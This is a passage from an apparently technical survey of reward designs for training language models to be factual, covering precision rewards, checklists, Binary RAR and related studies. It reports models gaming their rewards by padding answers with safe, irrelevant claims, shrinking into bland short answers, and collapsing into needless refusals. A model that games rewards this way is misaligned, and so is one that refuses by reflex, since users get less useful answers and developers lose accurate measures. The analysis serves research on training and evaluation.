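| 5 | 0.79 | 2.88 | −5.60 |

Under average precision, the highest-scoring answer says only that NVIDIA designs graphics processors, which doesn't tell the user who runs the company. With $c=1$, the summed reward is highest for an answer that includes four claims and omits only the guess about California. With $c=9$, the co-founder claim is exactly at the threshold, so including it doesn't change the expected reward. Under an all-or-nothing reward, each extra claim also adds risk, because one false claim loses the reward for the whole answer.

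Neither rule discourages truisms. Each truism adds almost a full point to the sum, and it raises the average of any answer that contains something less certain.

Both rules also favour vagueness. If NVIDIA was founded in 1993, it was founded in the 1990s, so the vaguer claim is always at least as likely to be true. If the model assigns a probability of 70% to the year and 95% to the decade, then with $c=1$ the expected reward is 0.4 for naming the year and 0.9 for naming the decade. A developer could multiply the reward and penalty for the specific claim by a weight, but the weight would have to exceed 2.25 for the year to have the higher expected reward. With $c=9$, no positive weight would help, because the expected reward for the year is negative.

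### Penalties and confidence thresholds

The threshold for a summed reward also appears in research on how to grade language models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose adding an instruction to each test question: answer only if you are more than $t$ confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$. Substituting that penalty for $c$ gives $c/(1+c)=t$, so answering pays exactly when the model's confidence is above the stated threshold. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the middle one, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

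*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of this work, shows that partial credit for declining to answer creates the same incentive as penalizing mistakes. With a threshold of 0.75, a correct answer could earn 1, a refusal 0.75 and a mistake 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, the scores under the penalty rule.

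Kalai and colleagues are mainly concerned with the opposite problem, bluffing. Most benchmarks give a refusal the same zero as a wrong answer, so $c=0$ and even a wild guess is worth making. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed in 2025 graded this way. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. The same inequality explains both bluffing when errors carry no penalty and excessive caution when the penalty is too high.

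Kalai and colleagues had four newer models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice. The same model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. All four models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones, so some of the caution was needless. Suppose this procedure withholds eight wrong answers and two correct ones. The score falls by two under plain accuracy, but under the penalty rule it changes by $8c-2$, which is a gain whenever $c$, the penalty for a wrong answer, is above 0.25.

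If the question states the threshold, the same model can guess on a quiz and hold back on a medical question, whereas a factuality reward with a fixed, unstated $c$ trains the model to use one threshold for everything. The theory also concerns answers to single questions. For biographies and other long texts, the 2025 paper suggests treating a response with any falsehood as an error, but notes that considering how many there are would be natural. Applying the threshold to each claim takes the number of falsehoods into account, but still gives no credit for choosing claims that answer the question.

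### Precision, detail and relevance in one reward

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen and colleagues tried to raise precision without making answers bland. They describe two ways a model can exploit a simpler reward. If the reward is precision alone, the model can give less detail, since one correct fact is much easier to produce than fifty and has the same precision. If the reward also counts correct claims, the model can write about something else. At the extreme, it could recite the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes is. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, claimed that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well on both precision and detail.

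Their reward therefore has three terms:

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}(y\succ y_{\text{ref}})$$

$T$ is the number of claims that VeriScore extracts from the answer, and $F$ is the number of those it finds supported. The first term is a slightly modified form of precision. The second rewards detail, but each further claim adds less than the one before. The third adds $\mu$ if a language model judges the answer $y$ better than a reference model's answer $y_{\text{ref}}$. The trained model reasons before it answers, and all three terms apply only to the final answer. Output in the wrong format receives −1 instead.

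Chen and colleagues add 1 to the denominator of precision to avoid dividing by zero, and this change by itself also discourages one-line answers. When every claim is correct, an answer with one claim scores 0.50, one with five scores 0.83, and one with fifty scores 0.98. For the NVIDIA question, the expected score is highest with three claims (0.710), slightly lower with four (0.708), and only 0.495 with one.

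It still favours a short, perfect answer over a long one with some errors. The table compares an answer with 5 correct claims out of 5 and an answer with 40 correct out of 50, before any points from the judge:

| | 5 of 5 correct | 40 of 50 correct |
|---|---|---|
| $F/(T+1)$ | 0.833 | 0.784 |
| $\log(1+F)$ | 1.792 | 3.714 |
| Reward at $\lambda=0$ | **0.833** | 0.784 |
| Reward at $\lambda=0.01$ | **0.851** | 0.821 |
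| Reward at $\lambda=0.1$ | 1.013 | **1.156** |

With the natural logarithm, the long answer scores higher when $\lambda$ is above $0.049/1.922$, or about 0.026. With ordinary precision, the gap would be 0.2 instead of 0.049, so $\lambda$ would have to exceed 0.104.

The detail term also lowers the confidence needed to add a claim. For the answer with five correct claims, adding a sixth at $\lambda=0$ raises the expected reward only if the claim is more than 83% likely to be supported, and at $\lambda=0.1$ this threshold falls to 75%.

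Chen and colleagues set $\lambda=0$ and $\mu=0.1$ for their main model, so its reported gain in detail came without the detail term. The judge's verdict can also favor detail. A win adds 0.1, about twice the gap between the two answers' scores, so the long answer would earn more if it beat the reference and the short one didn't.

### What each term did to the answers

To teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason about facts before answering, Chen and colleagues sampled ten responses to each of about 3,000 questions and fine-tuned the model on the most precise response to each. This selection alone made the model's answers less detailed. The average number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5, while precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%. The win rate was 51.0%.

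They then used GRPO on about 4,000 more questions and repeated the training with different terms in the reward. The table gives averages over six sets of test questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was the judge during training, but GPT-4o judged the comparisons used for the win rates.

| Terms in the reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
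| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The main model, which used both the precision and relevance terms, gained 23.1 points of precision. It made 23% more supported claims than the original model and about half as many unsupported ones, so the gain did not come just from leaving claims out.

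Training on precision alone made the answers less useful but not less detailed, perhaps partly because of the changed denominator. Adding the detail term raised both precision and detail but lowered the win rate further, to 36.9%. Chen and colleagues examined the answers and found more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. Such statements are easy to get right and easy to add, so they raise both precision and detail.

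Among the five trained versions, the one with the highest win rate made the fewest supported claims. So when the reward doesn't check relevance, counting correct claims is a poor way to tell whether answers are bland.

With all three terms, $\lambda$ controls how much the model writes. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 added 15.2 supported and 6.2 unsupported claims per answer, so about 29% of the added claims were unsupported. Precision hardly changed because the answers already had a similar share of unsupported claims. The lower win rate of 45.7% suggests that the added claims were often irrelevant.

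The main model's results also varied between the test sets behind the averages. The number of supported claims barely changed on two of the six, LongFact (36.8 to 37.2) and FAVA (30.7 to 30.8). It rose most on the hard questions from Factory, from 7.8 to 20.2, and precision there rose from 22.2% to 54.8%. But this was also the only set on which the model lost more comparisons than it won (a 47.1% win rate). This resembles the answer about Leon Wildes, and could mean that the model still filled out answers to hard questions with safe background.

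DPO produced less useful answers in the same study. Trained on pairs chosen for precision, it reached nearly the same precision as the main model (67.8%) with 25.7 supported claims, but won only 37.8% of comparisons. The pairs weren't chosen for relevance, so this result doesn't show that DPO itself was the cause. GRPO trained on precision alone also lost more comparisons than it won.

Automatic measures give fairly strong evidence for the main model. Chen and colleagues used different language models in training and evaluation to verify claims and compare answers. But both stages used the same VeriScore procedure, and nobody checked the answers by hand, which the researchers attribute to cost.

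### A checklist of what the model knows

Besides using a relevance judge to compare whole answers, developers can discourage blandness by listing the facts a good answer should contain and rewarding the model for covering them. In an answer about Leon Wildes, general remarks about immigration law would then earn nothing for coverage, because they wouldn't be on the list. A list can also reward specific statements if it includes "founded in 1993" and the verifier rejects "founded in the 1990s" as a match.

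In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, a team at Baidu builds such lists from the model's own knowledge. Before training, the method, KLCF, samples eight answers to each question from the model. A program extracts their claims, checks them against Wikipedia and keeps the supported ones. Removing duplicates and unimportant claims leaves about 10 or 11 facts per question. Because the list contains only facts the model has already stated, KLCF avoids the problem Lin and colleagues found when they trained a model on answers containing facts it hadn't learned.

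A verifier then marks each listed fact as consistent with a new answer, contradicted by it or missing. KLCF combines three factual rewards:

- Recall is the share of listed facts that the answer states correctly.
- Checklist precision is the number of facts stated correctly divided by the number stated correctly or contradicted.
- Truthfulness is the average score, from 0 to 1, that a separate model gives to all the answer's claims, whether or not they are on the list.

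Rewarding recall alone encourages guessing, because contradicting a listed fact scores no worse than omitting it. Truthfulness is an average, so rewarding it alone favours the safest claims. Combining them makes these incentives counteract each other. Suppose an answer makes ten claims with an average truthfulness of 0.95 and correctly covers five of ten listed facts without contradicting any. With the weights the Baidu team preferred (a quarter each for recall and checklist precision, and a half for truthfulness), adding another listed fact raises the expected reward if the fact is more than about 76% likely to be true. A claim that isn't on the list must score above 0.95 for truthfulness to raise the reward. KLCF therefore encourages some risk, but only for facts that matter to the answer.

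The full reward also includes a small preference score for general quality, a penalty for bad formatting, and a length penalty that starts at 850 tokens.

The next table compares the results of training Qwen2.5-14B, another 2024 model, with different factual rewards. Recall is VeriScore's $\min(1, S/K)$, with a target $K$ of 32 supported claims for LongWiki, a set of Wikipedia-based questions, and 64 for LongFact. Win rates are against the original model with ten example answers in its prompt.

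| Factual rewards | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact recall | LongFact precision | LongFact win rate | Factory win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.661 | 0.435 | 0.614 | 0.685 | – | – |
| Checklist only | 0.678 | 0.424 | 0.729 | 0.672 | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| Truthfulness only | 0.369 | 0.724 | 0.633 | 0.793 | 36.8% | 15.3% |
| Both (KLCF) | 0.681 | 0.552 | 0.776 | 0.704 | 94.6% | 65.5% |

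The truthfulness reward alone produced the most accurate but least useful answers. Recall fell by almost half on LongWiki. It rose slightly on LongFact, but the model still lost most comparisons, probably because its answers had become bland, which the claim count doesn't measure. The checklist reward alone increased coverage and slightly lowered precision. KLCF improved both recall and precision on both datasets, but its precision was well below that of the truthfulness reward alone.

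A 95% win rate is not very hard to achieve against a model that had never learned to follow instructions. The team also trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had already learned to do so. Its recall on LongFact rose from 0.412 to 0.686 and its precision from 0.788 to 0.808, and the trained model won 97.6% of comparisons on LongFact and 67.1% on Factory.

How much of this depends on the checklist is less clear. In another comparison, the team started from a reasoning version of the 14B model and also tested FActScore as the reward, with and without a bonus for the number of claims:

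| Reward | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact win rate | Factory win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 0.472 | 0.647 | 29.6% | 30.2% |
| FActScore and number of claims | 0.616 | 0.568 | 70.3% | 61.5% |
| KLCF | 0.663 | 0.597 | 79.3% | 66.5% |

Simply counting claims achieved at least three quarters of KLCF's advantage over FActScore alone in recall and in both win rates. This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that rewarding detail made answers less useful. One likely reason is that the judges used different criteria. KLCF's judge ranked answers by factuality and comprehensiveness, so more facts would count in an answer's favour, while Chen and colleagues' judge assessed how well each answer followed the instruction.

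An example from the KLCF study shows both improvement and padding. Asked about the lawyer Amal Clooney, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave the wrong birthday, Oxford college and American law school before this training. The trained model corrected all three but wrote a much longer answer. Its added sections on her professional networks, impact and critics were mostly general remarks, such as that she often speaks at conferences and universities. These remarks earn no recall credit from a checklist, but they can still raise the average truthfulness score if they are safe enough.

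Building the lists and training the reward models took about 20 hours on four H100 processors. KLCF then no longer had to search for evidence, so it scored the answers in 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 for FActScore. At that rate, the time saved makes up for the preparation time after about 78 steps. The saving would be smaller against a faster FActScore setup. In the team's own test with many requests running in parallel, FActScore took 10.6 seconds per answer and KLCF took 2.0.

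The team describes the lists as permanently reusable, including for models of other sizes. But a list made from one model's answers records what that model could state, so another model may know more or less than the list contains. New questions also need new lists. KLCF can't teach a model facts missing from its eight sampled answers, and the list leaves out true claims that Wikipedia doesn't support.

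### Key points from retrieved pages

When a model answers from web pages, the pages can supply the checklist. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, call their method RioRAG. For each question, a language model extracts relevant key points from each retrieved page separately. It then merges them into one list, removing duplicates and recording disagreements between sources. The reward is the share of key points that the answer covers. If the answer's length $l$ exceeds a limit $l_0$, the reward is multiplied by

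$$\exp\!\left[-k\left(\frac{l-l_0}{\tau}\right)^m\right]$$

where $k$, $\tau$ and $m$ control how quickly it shrinks. These settings could bring back the pressure to be brief. With $k=m=1$ and $l_0=\tau=500$ tokens, for example, a 1,000-token answer keeps 37% of its reward. If it covers eight of ten key points, it scores 0.29, less than a 500-token answer that covers four.

RioRAG has no separate penalty for false claims, so an invented sentence lowers the reward only if it makes the answer too long. Hallucinations still fell in the experiments, presumably because the easiest way to cover the key points is to take them from the retrieved pages. Wu and colleagues' longer answers became more consistent with their source passages for a similar reason.

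Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 questions and compared RioRAG with several other methods. They measured fact recall, the share of facts in a reference answer that the model's answer contains. On LongFact, fact recall was 72.8% for RioRAG, 62.8% for DPO and 49.6% for only giving a model the retrieved pages. On RAGChecker, a collection of questions from ten domains, the hallucination measure was 20.9 for RioRAG and 27.8 for DPO. RioRAG's improvement over the closest competitor on that measure, a fine-tuned model, was mostly in coverage. That model scored 22.6 for hallucination, but its fact recall was only 54.2%, compared with 66.3% for RioRAG.

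Several changes to the reward lowered fact recall on LongFact:

| Version | Fact recall | Information density |
|---|---|---|
| Complete RioRAG | 72.8 | 138.8 |
| No length penalty | 56.2 | 91.3 |
| One score from a 32-billion-parameter judge | 54.7 | 97.2 |
| Checklist made from whole pages, without extracting key points first | 37.0 | 77.3 |

Information density is the number of facts relative to the answer's length. Without the length penalty, the model wrote overly long answers while its reward stayed almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues call this reward hacking, though the flat reward suggests that the extra text gained the model very little. Surprisingly, the longer answers also covered fewer facts. The results have no margins of error, and the variants differ by large amounts, so the exact contribution of each part is uncertain.

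Wang and colleagues' method doesn't need people to write reference answers or lists, but it requires a web search for each question, an extraction step for each page and a merging step. Computing the reward took 2.32 seconds per training example with these steps run in sequence, about twice as long as asking a judge for a single score (1.19 seconds). Running them in parallel cut this to 0.98 seconds. Because the list is built from the retrieved pages, the model is rewarded for repeating a mistake if those pages repeat it, and it gets no credit for a correct point that none of them mentions.

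## One verdict on the whole answer

Relevance judges, checklists and length penalties keep answers informative but make a reward more complicated. Chen, Asai and colleagues used a simpler one, Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR), which gives a whole answer 1 if a verifier finds no factual error in it and 0 otherwise. It is the strongest challenge to finer scoring, because models trained with it made fewer false claims and stayed more useful than models trained on claim-by-claim verdicts.

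A preference score is also a single number for a whole answer, but it mixes accuracy with detail, tone and anything else that affects the judge's rating. In one example from Chen and colleagues, correcting the factual error in an answer raised a general-purpose judge's rating by only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10. Under Binary RAR, correcting the only error in an answer raises the reward from 0 to 1.

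### How Binary RAR grades an answer

Chen and colleagues collected the evidence before training. They took prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, and kept those whose answers contained checkable facts. For each prompt, they ran a Google search based on its WildChat answer and saved up to ten web pages. They discarded prompts with fewer than three pages.

During training with GRPO, the model writes eight answers to each prompt. For each answer, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages from the saved pages. The verifier, Qwen3-32B, reads the passages, the prompt and the whole answer and looks for contradictions. This method doesn't split the answer into claims, so it is two to four times as fast as VeriScore.

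Under its instructions, the verifier doesn't count omissions as errors, and it accepts information missing from the passages if nothing there contradicts it. An answer that places NVIDIA's founding in Texas therefore earns 0. The answer earns 1 if it says "California", leaves out the place, drops the sentence, or is replaced by "I don't know". An invented detail also earns 1 if the passages don't cover its subject, whereas VeriScore would count it as unsupported.

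### Results on Qwen3

Chen and colleagues trained two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B. For long answers, the hallucination rate in the table is the percentage of claims that retrieved evidence didn't support, averaged over biographies and questions about other, often obscure, subjects. For short questions, it is the percentage answered wrongly when the model could also say "I don't know". AlpacaEval is a length-corrected win rate on general instructions, judged by GPT-4.1.

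| Training | Hallucination, long answers | Hallucination, short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the most accurate answers | 60.9 | 60.2 | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| GRPO, general judge | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
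| GRPO, Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.2 | 68.7 | 41.7 | 58.7 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 46.9 | 62.2 | 38.4 | 57.5 |
| GRPO, Binary RAR | 37.7 | 41.9 | 43.0 | 58.2 |

What a reward measures can matter more than how much text it covers. The general judge and Binary RAR both scored whole answers, but the general judge raised the hallucination rate of Qwen3-8B's long answers, while Binary RAR cut it by more than a third.

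Binary RAR's lead over VeriScore on the 8B model's long answers is small and comes almost entirely from biographies (45.8 against 51.7). On the other long-answer test the two are nearly level, at 29.2 and 29.5. They differ more on AlpacaEval, where the VeriScore model lost 12.5 points and the Binary RAR model lost 0.8.

The biographies became much shorter without losing much correct information. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones went from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all of the drop was in false claims. The model could have replaced specific facts with general ones without changing the number of correct claims, but the AlpacaEval results give no sign of a loss in usefulness. Its answers there also became shorter, and its win rate without the length correction stayed at about 59%.

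On short questions the model learned to decline. For PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects, the published rates imply these changes:

| PopQA, Qwen3-8B | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 71% | 8% |
| After Binary RAR | 18% | 27% | 55% |

For every 100 questions, the model gave about 2 fewer correct answers and 44 fewer wrong ones. When it had to guess, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so training had not erased the answers.

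### Why the model doesn't decline everything

Binary RAR gives a refusal the same reward as a correct answer. A model that is 90% sure of an answer can expect a reward of 0.9 for giving it and 1 for declining, so the reward alone favours declining whenever there is any doubt. KnowRL, a method for short questions, also rewards declining. Its reward includes +2 for a correct answer, +1 for declining and −1 for a mistake, so by that term alone, answering is the better choice only when the model is more than 67% sure. When Amatya and colleagues retrained KnowRL, every run that used the released learning rate, or that skipped an initial fine-tuning stage, collapsed into refusals.

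In Binary RAR, the KL penalty works against this. For any reward, the policy that maximises the penalised objective is

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a reward of 0 or 1, every error-free answer is multiplied by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, so these answers keep their proportions to one another. At $\beta=0.001$ the factor is $e^{1000}$, and answers with errors practically vanish.

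Suppose that before training, 50% of a model's answers say NVIDIA was founded in Texas, 30% say California, 15% don't mention the place and 5% decline. At the optimum, the wrong Texas answers disappear and the rest keep their relative proportions, so 60% say California, 30% leave out the place and 10% decline. If, on another question, the model is right 2% of the time, wrong 90% and declines 8%, the same rule leaves 20% correct answers and 80% refusals. Refusals therefore grow most where the model would have been wrong, which matches the PopQA results.

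In the 2026 conference version of their work, Chen and colleagues claim to show theoretically that training preserves the distribution of error-free answers. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about training on checkable rewards in general. It also points out that a model can't discover an answer it initially gives zero probability. Binary RAR can therefore make a model state facts it already knows more often, but can't teach it new ones.

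Answers can get shorter even when training preserves the proportions among error-free answers, because longer answers are more likely to contain an error. Suppose the original model writes 5 claims in 10% of its answers and 20 claims in the other 90%, and each claim is 95% likely to be true. The short answers are error-free 77% of the time and the long ones 36%, so short answers rise from 10% to 19% of the total at the optimum. If each claim is only 80% likely to be true, they rise to 76%.

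This property doesn't depend on an all-or-nothing reward. If the reward is the share of correct claims, every error-free answer also earns 1, so an accurate verifier would lead to almost the same optimum at a small $\beta$. The two rewards differ in how they handle verifier mistakes. If VeriScore finds no support for one true claim out of 20, the answer scores 0.95. At $\beta=0.001$, the optimum multiplies its probability by $e^{-50}$ relative to a bland answer that passes in full. The reward therefore favors statements for which support is easy to find. A falsely reported contradiction would lower an answer's probability even more under Binary RAR, but such mistakes are presumably less common than failures to find support.

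The trained models did not reach the optimum that has these properties, since more than a third of the claims in their long answers still failed the test. With a weak penalty ($\beta=0.001$), Chen and colleagues found that the model exploited Binary RAR by writing short, uninformative answers, which lowered both its hallucination rate and its AlpacaEval score. Raising $\beta$ to 0.003 prevented this. So the claim in the conference version's lay summary that models can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers holds only if the penalty is strong enough.

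The description of this test doesn't name the model, and the training settings list $\beta=0.001$ for the main Qwen3-8B run and 0.003 for Qwen3-4B. The settings are consistent if the test used the 4B model, but if it used the 8B model, the headline results come from a setting that the same researchers describe as failing.

*From Refuse to Richness* (2026) reports the same drift towards brevity. In early runs that rewarded only factual support, an 8-billion-parameter model's answers became much shorter within a few training steps. The researchers responded by giving very short answers a fixed penalty without sending them to the judge.

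### Long answers seldom pass

An answer with 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, has a $0.95^{20}\approx36\%$ chance of containing no error. Adding another claim multiplies this chance by that claim's probability of being true, so it can never raise the expected reward. A model therefore can't increase its reward by padding an answer with truisms, as it can with finer rewards.

A single verdict gives an answer a reward of 1 if it is error-free and 0 otherwise. If the answer has a chance $Q$ of being error-free, adding a claim that is true with probability $p$ lowers the expected reward by $Q(1-p)$. For a claim that is 90% certain, the reduction is 0.09 when $Q=0.9$ but only 0.001 when $Q=0.01$. The incentive to leave out doubtful claims is therefore weakest in answers with the most errors. Correcting four of five errors also does not raise the reward, because the remaining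 error keeps it at 0.

This makes the reward sparse. If each answer to a prompt has a 10% chance of passing, all eight answers in a group fail $0.9^8=43\%$ of the time, and GRPO gets no training signal from that group. At a pass rate of 36%, this happens in only 3% of groups. Chen and colleagues did not try Binary RAR with DPO or supervised fine-tuning, because for many prompts every answer received the same reward, which would have made collecting training data inefficient.

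GRPO gives each answer a single advantage, so it can reinforce the errors in an above-average answer. A sparse, all-or-nothing reward helps because only answers without detected errors have a positive advantage. However, it treats an answer with 19 true claims and one false one no better than an answer with 20 false ones.

How often long answers pass depends heavily on whether every claim must be supported or merely not contradicted. Song and colleagues found evidence supporting 55% of the claims they sampled and contradicting only 2.8%. If those rates applied independently to each claim, 57% of 20-claim answers would have no contradicted claims, but only about one in 156,000 would have every claim supported. Errors cluster in practice, so the real gap is smaller. Still, checking only for contradictions is probably a large part of why Binary RAR is workable for long answers.

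### Requiring support for every claim

Wang, Yang and colleagues, at Peking University and Xiaomi, used the stricter rule. They split each answer into claims and rewarded the answer only if a reference text supported every claim. To get enough successes, they built open-ended questions from quiz questions that one of their models had answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts. They also used dynamic sampling, which replaces prompts whose answers all earn the same reward, and trained without a KL penalty.

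Their reward for long answers is

$$R=f_{\text{claim}}-0.2\,p_{\text{format}}-0.2\,p_{\text{density}}$$

where $f_{\text{claim}}$ is 1 if every claim has support and 0 otherwise, and $p_{\text{format}}$ is 1 for garbled or repetitive text. The density penalty $p_{\text{density}}$ is 1 for an answer with no extra details, 0.5 for one with some, and 0 for a rich one.

This penalty offsets only a little of the pressure to be brief. A bare answer with one claim that is 95% likely to be correct has an expected reward of $0.95-0.2=0.75$. A longer answer that the judge counts as rich avoids the penalty. If its claims are independent and each is 95% likely to be correct, its expected reward is 0.77 with five claims but 0.74 with six, so the bare answer does better against any answer with more than five claims.

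The next table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. The counts are the published number of claims per answer multiplied by the share that were correct. Each set has 100 questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the claims using search.

| Qwen3-4B | LongFact, correct | LongFact, false | Biographies, correct | Biographies, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.3 | 2.3 | 4.8 | 11.8 |
| Trained, judge checks the final answer | 10.8 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
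| Trained, judge checks a summary of the reasoning | 14.3 | 0.4 | 6.1 | 1.9 |

On LongFact, where 90% of the model's claims were already correct, training removed about two false claims per answer along with six to ten correct ones. On biographies, where most claims were false, it removed more than nine false claims, and one version added correct ones. An all-or-nothing reward may remove mostly false claims when a model knows little but also discard a lot of true detail when it knows more. The claim counts for Binary RAR can't settle this, because Chen and colleagues report them only for biographies. The missing KL penalty and the stricter evidence rule could also explain the losses on LongFact, and no version of the training isolates the effect of either.

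Part of the improvement on biographies came from refusals. Wang and colleagues found by hand that the trained Qwen3-4B models declined about 30% of these questions. They counted a refusal with no claims as correct, which helped raise the share of fully correct responses from 5% to 44%. Apart from these refusals, the models gave error-free answers to about 14 of every 100 questions. Their other model, MiMo-7B, declined about 20%, and its best score was 21.2%, so nearly all of its successes may have been refusals.

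The reward for short questions discouraged guessing much less. A correct answer earned 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0, so answering had a higher expected reward than refusing whenever the model had more than a 10% chance of being right. MiMo-7B nevertheless learned caution first. Its rate of wrong answers on TriviaQA fell sharply in the first 40 steps, and its accuracy rose noticeably only after that.

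The caution depended on the wording of the prompt. In a separate test, half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the researchers left this instruction out of the test prompts, the model recognised none of the unanswerable questions.

They also tried two replacements for the density penalty. The first, a bonus for answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's, did not make answers longer, perhaps because the judge preferred short, accurate answers to long ones full of errors. The second, a reward for matching the original model's number of claims, did make answers longer, but it produced the lowest accuracy on all three long-answer tests.

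### Whether the single verdict makes the difference

Chen and colleagues attribute Binary RAR's success to judging the response as a whole and to using only two values. But Binary RAR and VeriScore also differ in what counts as an error, so the researchers tested three rewards in between:

| Reward | Unit judged | What counts against the answer | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary RAR | Whole answer | A contradiction | 0 or 1 |
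| Rating version of Binary RAR | Whole answer | A contradiction | 0 to 10 |
| VeriScore | Claim | Lack of support | Share of claims |
| Binary VeriScore | Claim | Lack of support | 0 or 1, divided at a share of 0.5 |
| Conflict-only VeriScore | Claim | A contradiction | Share of claims |

All three intermediate versions made answers less useful. The model trained on ratings exploited the verifier's tendency to rate certain styles higher. Binary VeriScore was still sensitive to style. With conflict-only VeriScore, the model added correct but less relevant statements.

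The comparison with the rating version is the most informative, because only the scale and the wording of the instructions changed. It suggests that having two values helps, possibly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If four answers score 0.89, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91, the best and worst get advantages of +1.4 and −1.4, even if the difference is noise. A reward with two values would often give them the same score. *Discretizing Reward Models* supports this explanation, since grouping the scores of ordinary reward models into a few levels reduced reward hacking.

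The test omits a reward that checks each claim for contradictions and gives 1 only if it finds none. Including that reward would settle the question of granularity. Binary VeriScore is not a substitute, because an answer can pass even when half its claims lack support.

The VeriScore baseline was also a weak form of graded reward. Chen and colleagues describe it as the percentage of correct claims, with no term for detail or relevance. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added a relevance term to a precision reward, answers became more useful. The fall in AlpacaEval may therefore be due more to the missing relevance term than to scoring individual claims.

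The stopping rule complicates the 8B comparison further. Chen and colleagues say they stopped training if a model lost more than 10% on any general test, and ended the VeriScore runs at 1,000 steps instead of the usual 2,000. Yet the reported 8B VeriScore model had lost 22.8% on AlpacaEval and 20% on ArenaHard, a similar test. An earlier version within the limit would have looked more useful but probably less accurate. The 4B results avoid this problem because no score fell by more than 8% with VeriScore. Binary RAR still led by 9.2 points on long-answer hallucination and 4.6 on AlpacaEval, so its advantage over VeriScore seems real.

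Wang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison of granularity. They extracted and checked claims the same way in both cases, and rewarded either the share of claims that were supported or only answers in which every claim was supported. The graded reward did slightly better on claim accuracy, and the difference was smaller for whole answers. They report this only as training curves, but the result doesn't suggest that the all-or-nothing rule is better in itself.

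*Only Say What You Know* retrained models with both kinds of reward in 2026. Its VeriScore reward follows the one by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, which includes terms for detail and relevance. The scores are VeriScore's F1, averaged over five sets of questions:

| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
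| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The two rewards never differ by more than 0.7 points, and each leads on two models. Both helped Llama considerably but helped the smaller Qwen models little. On biographies, Binary RAR raised Qwen3-8B's score only from 39.9 to 40.1. The precision and claim counts that Chen and colleagues originally reported imply a much larger gain, with F1 rising from about 31 to 48 if the target is 20 supported claims.

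This rerun is not neutral, because VeriScore was both one of the rewards and the measure of success, and the researchers were using the two rewards as baselines for their own method. In that method, VeriScore labels each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, GPT-5 rewrites the answer to rely only on the reliable steps, and the model learns to produce both the labels and the rewritten answer. Trained this way, Qwen3-8B scored 69.1 on average and 49.7 on biographies, higher than it did with either reward. The gain came from supervised training on answers that a much stronger model had edited, so it supports using step-by-step verdicts as training labels but doesn't show that they make a better reward.

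## Errors in the scorer and how training exploits them

A verifier makes mistakes whether it judges a whole answer or one claim at a time, and training can exploit any mistake that earns reward. Splitting the reward into parts might reduce this exploitation because each part is easier to judge, or increase it because each part adds verdicts that can be wrong.

### Narrow questions and blind spots

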